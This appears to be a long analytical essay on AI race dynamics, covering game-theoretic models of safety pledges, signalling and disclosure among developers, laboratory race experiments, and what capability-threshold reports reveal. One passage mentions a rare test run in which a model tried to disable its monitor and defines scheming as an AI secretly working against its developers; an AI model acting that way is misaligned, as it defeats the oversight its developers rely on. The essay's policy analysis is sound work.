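The advantage of conditional safety is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe rival is itself unsafe from the second round on, but the model leaves the risk of disaster out of its payoff. Without outside detection, adding that risk raises the strategy's threshold from 25% to 50%. This is still better than 64%, but the advantage now disappears once outsiders detect more than about 18% of unsafe rounds. The strategy also has no protection against mistakes. If one developer wrongly believes the other cut corners, it retaliates, the other copies it a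 round later, and the two can keep taking turns being unsafe.

Han and colleagues conclude that some risk-taking should be encouraged in long races, because conditional safety can make developers more careful than is good for them. For example, at a disaster risk of 30% and with no detection, two unsafe developers would earn more than two safe ones. This conclusion is based only on the developers' own gains and losses. In one variant of the model, a disaster also hurts the other competitors, but no variant includes harm to people outside the race, which is the subject of most of the argument about advanced AI. The copying process also only loosely resembles an industry with a handful of leading companies. A later experiment tested whether people use conditional strategies at all by having them play a race based on this model.

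### Pledges with penalties

In a short race, retaliation against a careless rival comes too late, so developers have to agree on safety before they start. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this agreement as a pledge.

They worry about ordinary penalties because a regulator cannot easily tell how risky a new technology is. A penalty on all unsafe development helps when the disaster risk lies in the dilemma range, but it also discourages risk-taking when the risk is low and all the developers would gain from speed. In their alternative, two developers can pledge to be safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and arranging it may cost something. A developer that refuses to pledge faces no penalty for being unsafe, but one that pledges and then acts unsafely is sanctioned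 by the other party or an outside institution.

This allows five strategies. A developer can pledge and keep its word, do the same and also accept a loss to punish cheats, or pledge and cheat. It can also refuse to pledge and be either safe or unsafe. Developers that pledge in good faith are safe only when the pledge is in force, and unsafe towards everyone else. Han and colleagues find that this arrangement gives socially beneficial outcomes at every level of disaster risk in a short race. At low risk, developers remain free to go fast, and in the dilemma range, safety does better than with punishment alone.

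In this model, a statement about safety practices has an effect because it carries a liability. Announcing caution without accepting a penalty has the same effect as saying nothing.

The result depends heavily on the penalty slowing the cheat down. In the main examples, an unsafe developer moves at 1.5 times the safe speed and the penalty subtracts 1 from that multiple, so a punished cheat moves at half the speed of a careful developer and loses its lead. It is hard to see how one AI company could do that to another, though a government that controlled access to computing power might be able to. The punisher must also notice the breach immediately, which brings back the problem of delay.

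### What rivals do when one developer slows down

A developer may also be careful without a pact and hope that others follow. Two papers from 2026 bear on whether they would.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. Above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices, which bind a firm in advance to a choice it might later regret, among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments.

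A binding commitment could make the committed firm safer, lead its rivals to become safer in response, or both. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives numbers that make it possible to separate the two effects. In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three, and finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. These assumptions come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk.

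One developer then commits to a lower share and its rivals adjust. The middle column below applies Gan's formula to the case where they do not adjust:

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if rivals stayed at 50% | Risk after rivals respond | Risk if all three adopted the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 61% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 67% | 65% | 40% |
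| 10% | 46% | 69% | 68% | 52% |

When one developer almost stops, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. About 14 of those 18 percentage points come from the restrained developer's own work becoming less dangerous, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down. A rule that held all three developers to the same share would cut the risk by 69 points.

The rivals might not slow down. With one of three competitors out of contention, each of the other two has about an even chance of winning instead of one in three. A head start changes the odds most when the contest is even, so each rival now gains more from speed. But each also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because it is more likely to win the prize. The effect of a small act of restraint depends on how large the prize is compared with the value that each developer would have anyway. With *N* developers, rivals slow down if the prize is more than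 *N* × (*N* − 2) times that value and speed up if it is less. With two developers they always slow down, but with three the prize must be more than 3 times that value, and with four more than 8 times. Gan's main example lies exactly on the boundary, so a small act of restraint there has no effect on rivals and only a large one slows them.

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole race, so none can reward or punish another's conduct. The fall from 50% to 35% therefore comes from self-interest, without any reciprocity. Conditional safety, as in the long races of Han and colleagues, might add to that fall, but only if the restrained developer could credibly threaten to speed up again. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold because developers would have that same freedom to speed up.

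Safety research also reduces the risk far more when developers agree to limit their speed. If every developer raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the racing developers increase capability research to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety research and a joint limit on speed, the risk would fall to about 4%. Gan uses this result to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it doesn't limit their speed or require them to publish the audit results.

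The model also challenges the view that openness about capability is the dangerous kind. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. All of them would then slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. For this to happen, they would have to share know-how and not just test scores. Any delay in publishing, or any research kept private, would bring back part of the race. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings. The result conflicts with Bostrom's argument that shared algorithms tighten competition, mainly because Bostrom assumes less complete sharing, with developers still racing for private advantages such as computing power and data.

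A developer may delay deployment to learn from a rival's release, even when the delay looks like caution or a response to the rival's caution. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy a risky AI system. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But the chance to learn from what happens to a rival that goes first can make both firms wait too long, as judged by their joint profits. Publishing what went wrong after a release would probably strengthen this motive to wait, since a developer can only learn from results it sees. That would slow the followers, but it would also make going first, and reporting honestly on the outcome, less attractive.

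## Signalling models: when a rival believes a safety claim

Conditional safety works in the race models because each developer sees exactly what its rival did. Real developers mostly have to rely on what their rivals tell them, and a developer benefits when others believe it is careful, whether or not that is true.

### Claims that cost nothing

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer does better if its rival is safe, even when it plans to go fast itself. The rival will be safe only if it expects the developer to be safe too, so careful and careless developers both have a reason to say they are careful. Economists call this cheap talk, a claim that a developer can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check.

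The public also gives developers reasons to make these claims. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. In the same article, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the race might not have escalated if AI companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thought they all gave in to the incentives, including the company that talked most about safety.

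Bayes' rule gives the effect of a claim on a rival's belief. Let *p* be the probability that the rival assigned to the developer being careful before it heard the claim. Let *h* be the chance that a careful developer would make the claim, and *f* the chance that a careless one would. After hearing it, the rival should believe that the developer is careful with probability

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

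Suppose *p* is 0.4. If every developer claims to be careful, *h* and *f* are both 1, and the belief stays at 0.4. If an auditor stops 70% of false claims and no true ones, *f* falls to 0.3 and the belief rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.69. This is just above 2/3, the point at which caution becomes the better choice in the assurance game.

### Signals that cost the careless more

In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers cannot tell less productive workers, who are worth 1 to them, from more productive workers, who are worth 2. Education does not affect productivity in the example, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, and the more productive workers get *y*\* units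 if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1. Education therefore separates the groups when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

A delayed release could work in the same way. Suppose it is worth $60 million to a developer for its rival to believe it is careful. Each week of delay costs a careless developer $20 million, but a careful one only $10 million, because it also values the lower risk of an accident. A delay of more than three weeks would then cost the careless developer more than the rival's belief is worth, while the careful developer would still gain from any delay shorter than six weeks.

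How much a developer loses by delaying depends on more than how careful it is. A developer with a long lead loses little by waiting, so a delay may show that it is ahead. A developer whose model doesn't work yet loses nothing, and would probably prefer to describe the extra weeks as safety testing. If careful developers always delay and half of the careless ones have technical problems that force them to, a delay raises the rival's belief that the developer is careful from 0.4 to only 0.57.

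A safety budget is even harder to interpret. The same engineers and computers can serve both safety and capability research, and a careless developer can relabel ordinary work as safety work at almost no cost. An outsider would need access to staff assignments and computing logs to tell the difference, and some classifications would still be a matter of opinion.

Signalling can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, when no more than half the workers are less productive, the more productive ones would be better off if nobody could signal and everyone received the average wage. Weeks of real testing are less wasteful because they also make the product safer. Spence also excludes people who signal often enough to build a reputation for accuracy. There are only a few leading AI developers and they publish repeatedly, so a false claim may make their later claims less credible if someone finds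 out.

### Building trust in small steps

A developer that responds to a rival's caution risks being exploited, whereas the employers in Spence's model only have to set a wage. The developer's problem is closer to the one between states that Kydd (2000) studied in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. Kydd's main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

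Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a two-round version of Kydd's model. Benign players prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, and hostile players prefer the reverse. Each player knows only its own type. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a factor *α*, so a small *α* means a small first step. In the second round, with payoffs in dollars:

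| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Both defect | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

Let *t* be the chance that the other player is benign. A hostile player that pretends to be benign in the first round gives up *α*/3, but with probability *t* it gains 2/3 by exploiting a trusting partner in the second round, so it won't pretend if *α* > 2*t*. By a similar calculation, a benign player will risk cooperating first if *α* < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), or at any stakes if *t* is at least 1/2.

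There is always some value of *α* between these limits, which is why Kydd thinks that trustworthy states can reassure each other however suspicious they are at first. At *t* = 1/3, the first step can be anything from two thirds of the final stakes to twice the final stakes. At *t* = 1/10, it has to be between 20% and 25% of the final stakes. Two very suspicious developers would have to choose a first step within that narrow range without knowing exactly how suspicious the other was.

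The experiment had 321 subjects, nearly all of them undergraduates. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and almost 85% when they were highest, so costlier signals were more informative, as the theory predicts. Cooperation between benign players was most common at intermediate stakes, also as predicted, but there was much less of it than the theory predicts. When initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

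The stakes in AI may also keep growing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to bind itself, for example with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But an aggressive state could keep the promise until it had a decisive advantage and then break it, because the gain would far outweigh the embarrassment. Intentions can also change as leaders are replaced or become used to having power. Both problems seem to apply to companies. A three-week delay on this year's model is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it were a month from winning the race or had a new chief executive.

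Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the other side is unsure of a country's capabilities and intentions. A signal then only has to shift the other side's beliefs enough to change how it acts. If a developer already thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful, a fairly weak signal might be enough.

### When silence counts as bad news

A developer that can prove what it did may not need a costly signal. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples who can stay silent but cannot lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number.

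Suppose a third party can verify the share of planned safety tests that an AI developer completed, and that share is equally likely to be 100%, 75%, 50% or 25%. If nobody publishes, rivals assume the average, 62.5%, so developers at 100% and 75% gain by publishing. Rivals then assume an average of 37.5% for those that haven't published, so developers at 50% publish as well. Rivals now know that any developer that still hasn't published is at 25%. Economists call this process unravelling.

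In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, as long as the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding any. This condition and some of the others often fail for safety information.

**The developer may have nothing to report.** *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) describes how a sender with bad news can hide among those who have no news. If half of all developers have no verified figure yet but are otherwise average, developers at 50% and 25% can stay silent, and rivals will put every silent developer at about 54%. The excuse is weaker if lacking a figure is itself a sign of carelessness.

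**Publishing may harm the developer.** Safety records can contain trade secrets, instructions for misuse or admissions that could be used against the developer in a lawsuit. If publishing hurts a developer as much as a 30-point drop in its apparent score, only the developer at 100% publishes, and rivals estimate everyone else's score at 50%. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that leading developers keep some of their safety research internal, and acknowledges there may be many harmless reasons for this. As long as such reasons are plausible, rivals can't treat silence as proof of carelessness.

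**The reader may not be able to take in everything.** In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the data, so the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer assumes the unreported items are no better than the worst one reported. By the same logic, a developer that ran forty tests and passed ten could fill a ten-test summary with passes, and a careful reader would learn only that it passed at least ten.

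**The claim may be too vague to check.** Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "We take safety seriously" is similarly vague, whereas "we completed these tests before release" is specific enough to check.

Grossman suggests a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down, when nobody can verify quality directly. A developer could promise to pay $100 million if its model caused a specified kind of incident. The promise would cost a careless developer with a 10% chance of an incident $10 million on average, and a careful one with a 2% chance only $2 million. But the developer might hide the incident, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

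### Certification by a third party

An auditor can examine confidential records and publish only a conclusion, which makes disclosure much less harmful to the developer. Grossman's warranties also depend on an objective party, who can weigh a diamond if the buyer complains. The less the rival trusted the developer beforehand, the better the auditor has to be. Suppose an audit never rejects a true claim. To raise the rival's belief in the claim above 2/3, it has to reject more than 25% of false claims if the rival's prior belief is 0.6, more than 67% if it is 0.4, and more than 87.5% if it is 0.2.

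Wrongly failing careful developers also makes a certificate less informative, because fewer of them hold one. If the auditor in the first example also rejected 20% of true claims, the probability that a developer that passed was careful would be only 0.64, and the rival would go fast.

These figures assume that the rival knows how reliable the auditor is. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be more lenient than it admits, and if it stopped only half of the false claims, the rival's belief would return to 0.57. A certificate for the safety budget would still depend on which work the auditor counted as safety. A private audit does little to increase a rival's trust unless the rival knows that a developer that failed the audit could not have released its model.

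In *Import AI 468* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* that any slowdown would need tools to verify both what companies disclose and whether they had slowed down.

### Warnings that look like manipulation

A developer might also tell its rival that AI is more dangerous than the rival thinks. The rival has a different reason to be suspicious of this claim, because the developer gains if it frightens the rival into slowing down. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) presented such warnings alongside the companies' own breakthroughs, and a competitor could reasonably wonder which company was expected to slow down first.

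*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, studies this problem using a model of two developers. Each developer has a private early-warning system that gives it evidence of a coming risk. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". In physics, hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Here, developers are so afraid of losing their position that they set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action.

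Fear of losing position can stop developers from starting a safety project that would benefit them both, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and prevents a disaster that would cost 100. Without a race, a developer should start the project once it thinks the disaster is more than 10% likely. If starting alone also means losing a lead worth 30, it waits until the probability is above 40%. If the probability is 30%, both developers would be better off if both did the project, but neither will start alone.

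Sharing evidence could help if one developer had seen something the other had not. Suppose the rival initially thinks the disaster is 10% likely. If the developer would always send a warning when the danger was real, and half the time when it was not, a warning would raise the rival's estimate only to 18%. If the rival would receive a warning only 10% of the time when the danger was not real, the estimate would rise to 53%, enough for the rival to act even on its own.

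The paper's second result is that selective disclosure can destroy this trust. A developer that believes its own warning may be tempted to show only the most alarming evidence, such as the one test run in a thousand in which a model tried to disable its monitor. The run may be genuine, but a rival that suspects selection can't tell how common the behaviour is and has reason to discount the next warning too. The paper finds that a warning is as credible as possible only if the rival can come close to verifying the evidence for itself.

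The paper also examines whether current early-warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning how well they hold up when developers can gain by misreporting. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and scheming is when an AI system secretly works against its developers' intentions.

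The ICML paper is about whether a rival believes a warning, but even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes everyone more worried about a larger one. If the winner takes almost everything, the pressure to be first remains. The race can speed up if each developer thinks its own system is more likely than its rival's to be safe. For example, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival wins has more reason to hurry as its estimate of the damage goes up. In this model, a warning shot slows the race only if it leads to new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm.

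### What a credible warning gives away

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is capable. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to say no to the next AI release*, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had performed well enough to pass its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. A rival could read that report as a warning or as a benchmark result. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help ordinary people make bioweapons, a former OpenAI researcher wrote in Lawfare that the industry's early-warning system had been triggered. Anthropic's disclosure also gave competitors some information about the model's knowledge of biology.

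A more detailed warning is easier to verify, but it usually also reveals more about capability. A bare statement that a model is dangerous reveals little but persuades few people. Full records of the model's behaviour, or access to the model itself, would be much more convincing but would also show a rival what is possible and perhaps how to achieve it.

Rivals with AI systems of similar strength are best able to verify a warning. In the race models, these are often the developers whose knowledge of each other's capabilities does the most harm. A developer far behind may have less reason to cut corners when it learns of a rival's capabilities, but it has no comparable system on which to reproduce the result.

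A developer could share the test instead of its own results and let rivals run it on their models. This reveals much less about the developer's system, and a rival is likely to trust what it sees for itself. But it works only if the rival's model is capable enough to show the dangerous behaviour. Otherwise the rival sees no such behaviour and may conclude that the warning was a bluff.

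## Experiments in which people race

Race models give different predictions of how developers respond to news of a rival, largely because their assumed payoffs differ. An experimenter can fix the payoffs and watch what people do, as Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Other economists have varied what players see of one another, though in simpler games.

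### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paired participants at random and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves them 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in that round: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and players don't know which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end receives 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize.

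After the race, the winner, or both players if they tied, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it, while a loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, so a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% risk. After each round, players saw both sides' choices and how far each had moved.

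Under these rules, a player can gain by being slightly less careful than a careful rival. Two players who are Safe for nine rounds get 59 units each. If one of them is Unsafe once and the other doesn't react, the Unsafe player wins by half a step. Even in the 90% group, the winner's risk of a setback is only 10%, and their expected payoff is about 99 units.

A single Unsafe move is nearly as attractive in the 90% group as in the 60% group. This may partly explain why the main preregistered hypothesis, that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, failed. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The researchers also expected a player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand with a choice among six lotteries, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That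 group is hard to compare with the others because 69% of its members were South African, against 23% of the 60% group.

### What the players reacted to

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the coefficient for a player who had just chosen Safe is 0.607. That multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8 (*e*^0.607), which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. A simpler version gives 0.863, which multiplies the odds by 2.4.

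The regression the researchers planned in advance gives a weaker result, with a coefficient of 0.282 (an odds ratio of 1.3) that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). This regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the larger estimate may come from differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other. The researchers warn against reading any of these coefficients as the effect of one move on the next.

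The evidence on falling behind is less firm than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest version of the analysis, each step a player is ahead multiplies their odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.74 when both players have just chosen Safe. This effect loses statistical significance when the player's own first-round choice is left out. In a version that ignores how position interacts with recent moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

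The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payoff from Unsafe at no risk. A real developer in second place can still have an accident and suffer the consequences.

The experiment gives some support to both claims behind the argument about disclosure. A rival's choices are information about its safety practices, and its progress is information about its capabilities. People seem to be more careful when their rival is careful, much like the conditionally safe players in Han's earlier model, and they may take more risks when a rival is ahead. But every player saw both kinds of information in every round, so the experiment cannot show what hiding one of them would do.

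In this race, players can work out a rival's safety choices from its progress, and vice versa. A rival that has just moved 1.5 steps must have chosen Unsafe, and anyone who has seen all its choices can add up its progress. A player who chose Safe in the first round and sees that the rival chose Unsafe is also half a step behind, and could be reacting to the rival's choice or to being behind.

Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so their rivals saw more unsafe choices than safe ones. Showing players each other's choices could therefore have made the average race less safe, even if every player responded to a rival's safe choices by playing safely too. Unlike these players, a real developer can announce the tests it ran without mentioning those it skipped.

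Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the same race, again with everything visible. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and was 56% for people. The best predictor of the next move was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two Gemini models. One model's reaction to a disclosure would therefore be a poor guide to another's, let alone to a company's. When Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

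### Hiding what a partner does

Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma have varied how well players can see each other's conduct. In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) had 204 students play the game in pairs. In each round, the players earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 16 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player earned 15. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing.

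Some players saw exactly what their partner had done. Others saw only a number that averaged 20 if both had cooperated and 18 if one had defected, plus random noise. They learned their earnings only when the match was over, so the points gave nothing away during play. The last column below puts mutual defection at 0% and mutual cooperation at 100%:

| What players saw after each round | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of the gains from cooperation they achieved |
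|---|---|---|
| The partner's exact choice | none | 85% |
| A number with a little noise | 1.4 | 77% |
| A number with more noise | 5.7 | 70% |
| A number that was mostly noise | 14.1 | 47% |
| Nothing | n/a | 27% |

All the groups began at about the same level of cooperation but differed by the third match. Players who saw exact choices and had just cooperated did so again 94% of the time if their partner had also cooperated, but only 43% of the time if the partner had defected. This supports the trust claim more strongly than the AI race does, because the experimenters changed what people could see. However, nobody can win this game outright, whereas a developer that responds to a breach one round late may already have lost the race.

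People can cooperate even when they see each other's choices imperfectly. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) found that players cooperated about as often when reports of their partner's choice were wrong 10% of the time as when the reports were exact. Players who received the unreliable reports were more lenient, and their most common cooperative strategies did not punish a partner after a single bad report. An honest error of known frequency is probably easier to forgive than an error in a safety report that a company wrote about itself. Delayed information may matter less than the race models imply, at least when there is no finish line. Aoyagi and Fréchette cite an experiment by Cason and Khan in which people contributed about as much to a common fund when they learned of others' contributions late as when they learned of them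 promptly.

### Seeing how well rivals are doing

Market experiments more closely resemble capability disclosure, because firms in them can see who is winning. The firms cooperate by holding back output to keep prices high. This is bad for customers, but it has the same structure as joint caution, since each firm gains if it alone stops cooperating.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, put 96 people into four-firm markets for 40 rounds. Everyone knew the market conditions and had summary figures for the other firms' choices. Half of them also saw what each rival had done and how much it had earned. In markets where firms chose quantities, this extra information raised average output in the last 20 rounds from 82.6 to 91.6. Output would have been 49.5 under full cooperation, 79.2 in the Nash equilibrium, and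 99 if price had equalled marginal cost. In markets where firms set prices, the extra information had no significant effect.

Huck and colleagues attribute the rise to imitation. While the price is above cost, the firm that sells the most also earns the most, so others copy it and push the price down for everyone. Developers could likewise copy a rival if they saw it get ahead by testing less. But the players saw choices and profits together, so either could have caused the rise.

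Fiala and Suetens (2017), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined 18 studies of markets with 71 studies in which people decide how much to pay into a common fund. Showing each member's contribution raised contributions to the fund by about 6 percentage points, while showing each member's earnings lowered them by about 12. The market studies showed the same pattern. This is the best laboratory evidence for treating information about conduct, such as contributions, differently from information about standing, such as earnings.

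The harm from showing earnings remained when Fiala and Suetens excluded studies designed to test feedback, but the benefit of showing choices was less robust. Players could not talk to each other in any of these studies. Fiala and Suetens cite a market experiment in which players could talk, and showing profits led to more cooperation. AI developers can also talk to each other, within the limits of competition law.

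Earnings are also an imperfect stand-in for capability, because a rival's high earnings in these games don't bring it any closer to winning a prize. In experiments that do have a prize, the effects of seeing a rival's progress vary:

- Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, had two players bid in two stages, with both paying whatever they bid. Between stages, players learned the rival's exact bid, only who was ahead, or only whether the bid had passed a cutoff. Total bids did not differ detectably. No group was left entirely in the dark, so this says little about secrecy.
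- Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, offered $40 for an innovation that might turn out to be impossible, at a cost of $6 per attempt. People tried more when rivals' earlier successes and failures stayed private.
- In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025), players searched harder for treasure immediately after seeing someone else find one.
- In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, where players had complete information, those who were level with their rival invested the most and those who were behind the least.

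The patent-race result fits the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that close races are the dangerous ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. The difference may arise because catching up in a patent race requires spending money, whereas an Unsafe move in the AI race earned more immediately. None of the four contests lets a player gain speed by giving up safety, so extra effort need not mean extra danger.

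### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows players one kind of information and hides the other in a race where speed costs safety. A modified version of the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed could do it, with pairs assigned at random to four groups:

| What players see of their rival | What a comparison with the "neither" group would test |
|---|---|
| Neither | |
| Safe and Unsafe choices only | Whether seeing a rival's conduct makes people more careful |
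| Progress only | Whether seeing a rival's capability makes people less careful |
| Both | Whether the two together work differently from either alone |

Everyone would still see their own progress, as developers do. The rival's progress would have to depend partly on chance, so that it no longer revealed the rival's choices. For example, each move could take a player either two steps or none, with a 50% chance of two steps after Safe and 75% after Unsafe. The averages would still be 1 and 1.5, but a player who thought the rival equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, and then saw it advance two steps, should raise the probability of Unsafe only to 60%. The experimenters would also have to hide each round's payoff until the end, because a Safe player who receives 0.6 instead of 1 knows that the rival chose Unsafe. Losers should face the risk of a setback too.

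Group averages would mix reactions to a rival's care with reactions to a rival's carelessness. The rival's opening move can separate them, because players choose it before they have seen anything and are paired at random. If people whose rival opened Safe are later more careful than people whose rival opened Unsafe, and this difference is larger where choices are visible, then seeing the rival's conduct caused the larger difference. Random head starts would similarly show whether learning a rival's position calms players who are far apart and alarms those who are close, as several of the race models predict.

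Players' Unsafe rates in the original experiment had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If the new experiment had a similar spread, it would need roughly 90 pairs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, counting each pair as a single observation. Four groups of that size would require 720 people. Paying them at the original rates, a fixed £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, would cost at most about £5,000.

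## What published dangerous-capability tests tell rivals

As in the AI race experiment, real developers often reveal caution and capability together when they publish dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example through hacking or the misuse of biology. How much rivals learn about the model's strength depends on how precisely the developer reports the results and whether rivals can already use the model.

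### Exact scores and thresholds

Suppose a rival thinks a model's score for hacking ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The developer can publish the exact score or say only whether it is above 80, the point at which its frontier safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

| What the developer publishes | What the rival still considers possible | Rival's best guess | Average error of that guess |
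|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 100 | 50 | 25 points |
| "Below 80" | 0 to 80 | 40 | 20 points |
| "Above 80" | 80 to 100 | 90 | 5 points |
| The exact score | That score, give or take the error in the test | That score | Close to zero |

Learning that a model scored above 80 narrows the range of possible scores to a fifth, but under these assumptions four models in five would score below 80, which hardly narrows the range. If a developer reports only whether each score is above or below 80, its rival's estimates will therefore be off by an average of 17 points.

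The pattern reverses when the rival already knows roughly how capable the model is. If the previous model scored 75 and the rival expects the new one to do at least as well, the possible scores run from 75 to 100. Learning that the score is above 80 then rules out only a fifth of that range, while learning that it is below 80 narrows it to between 75 and 80.

Real frameworks have several thresholds, so disclosing which ones a model has reached is more informative. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated all three versions of the model as "High" in cybersecurity but below the highest level, "Critical". That gives a rival both a lower and an upper limit on the model's capability. If High began at 50 and Critical at 80, the rival could place the model within that 30-point range.

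Rivals can also learn from comparing threshold statements over time. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6.2 Astra as "the first model we are deploying externally" at that level. GPT-6 Astra, released 75 days earlier, must therefore have had a lower rating. A rival could date the change to those 75 days without seeing any scores. The word "externally" leaves open whether OpenAI had an unreleased model that reached High sooner.

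### The GPT-6 Astra system card, item by item

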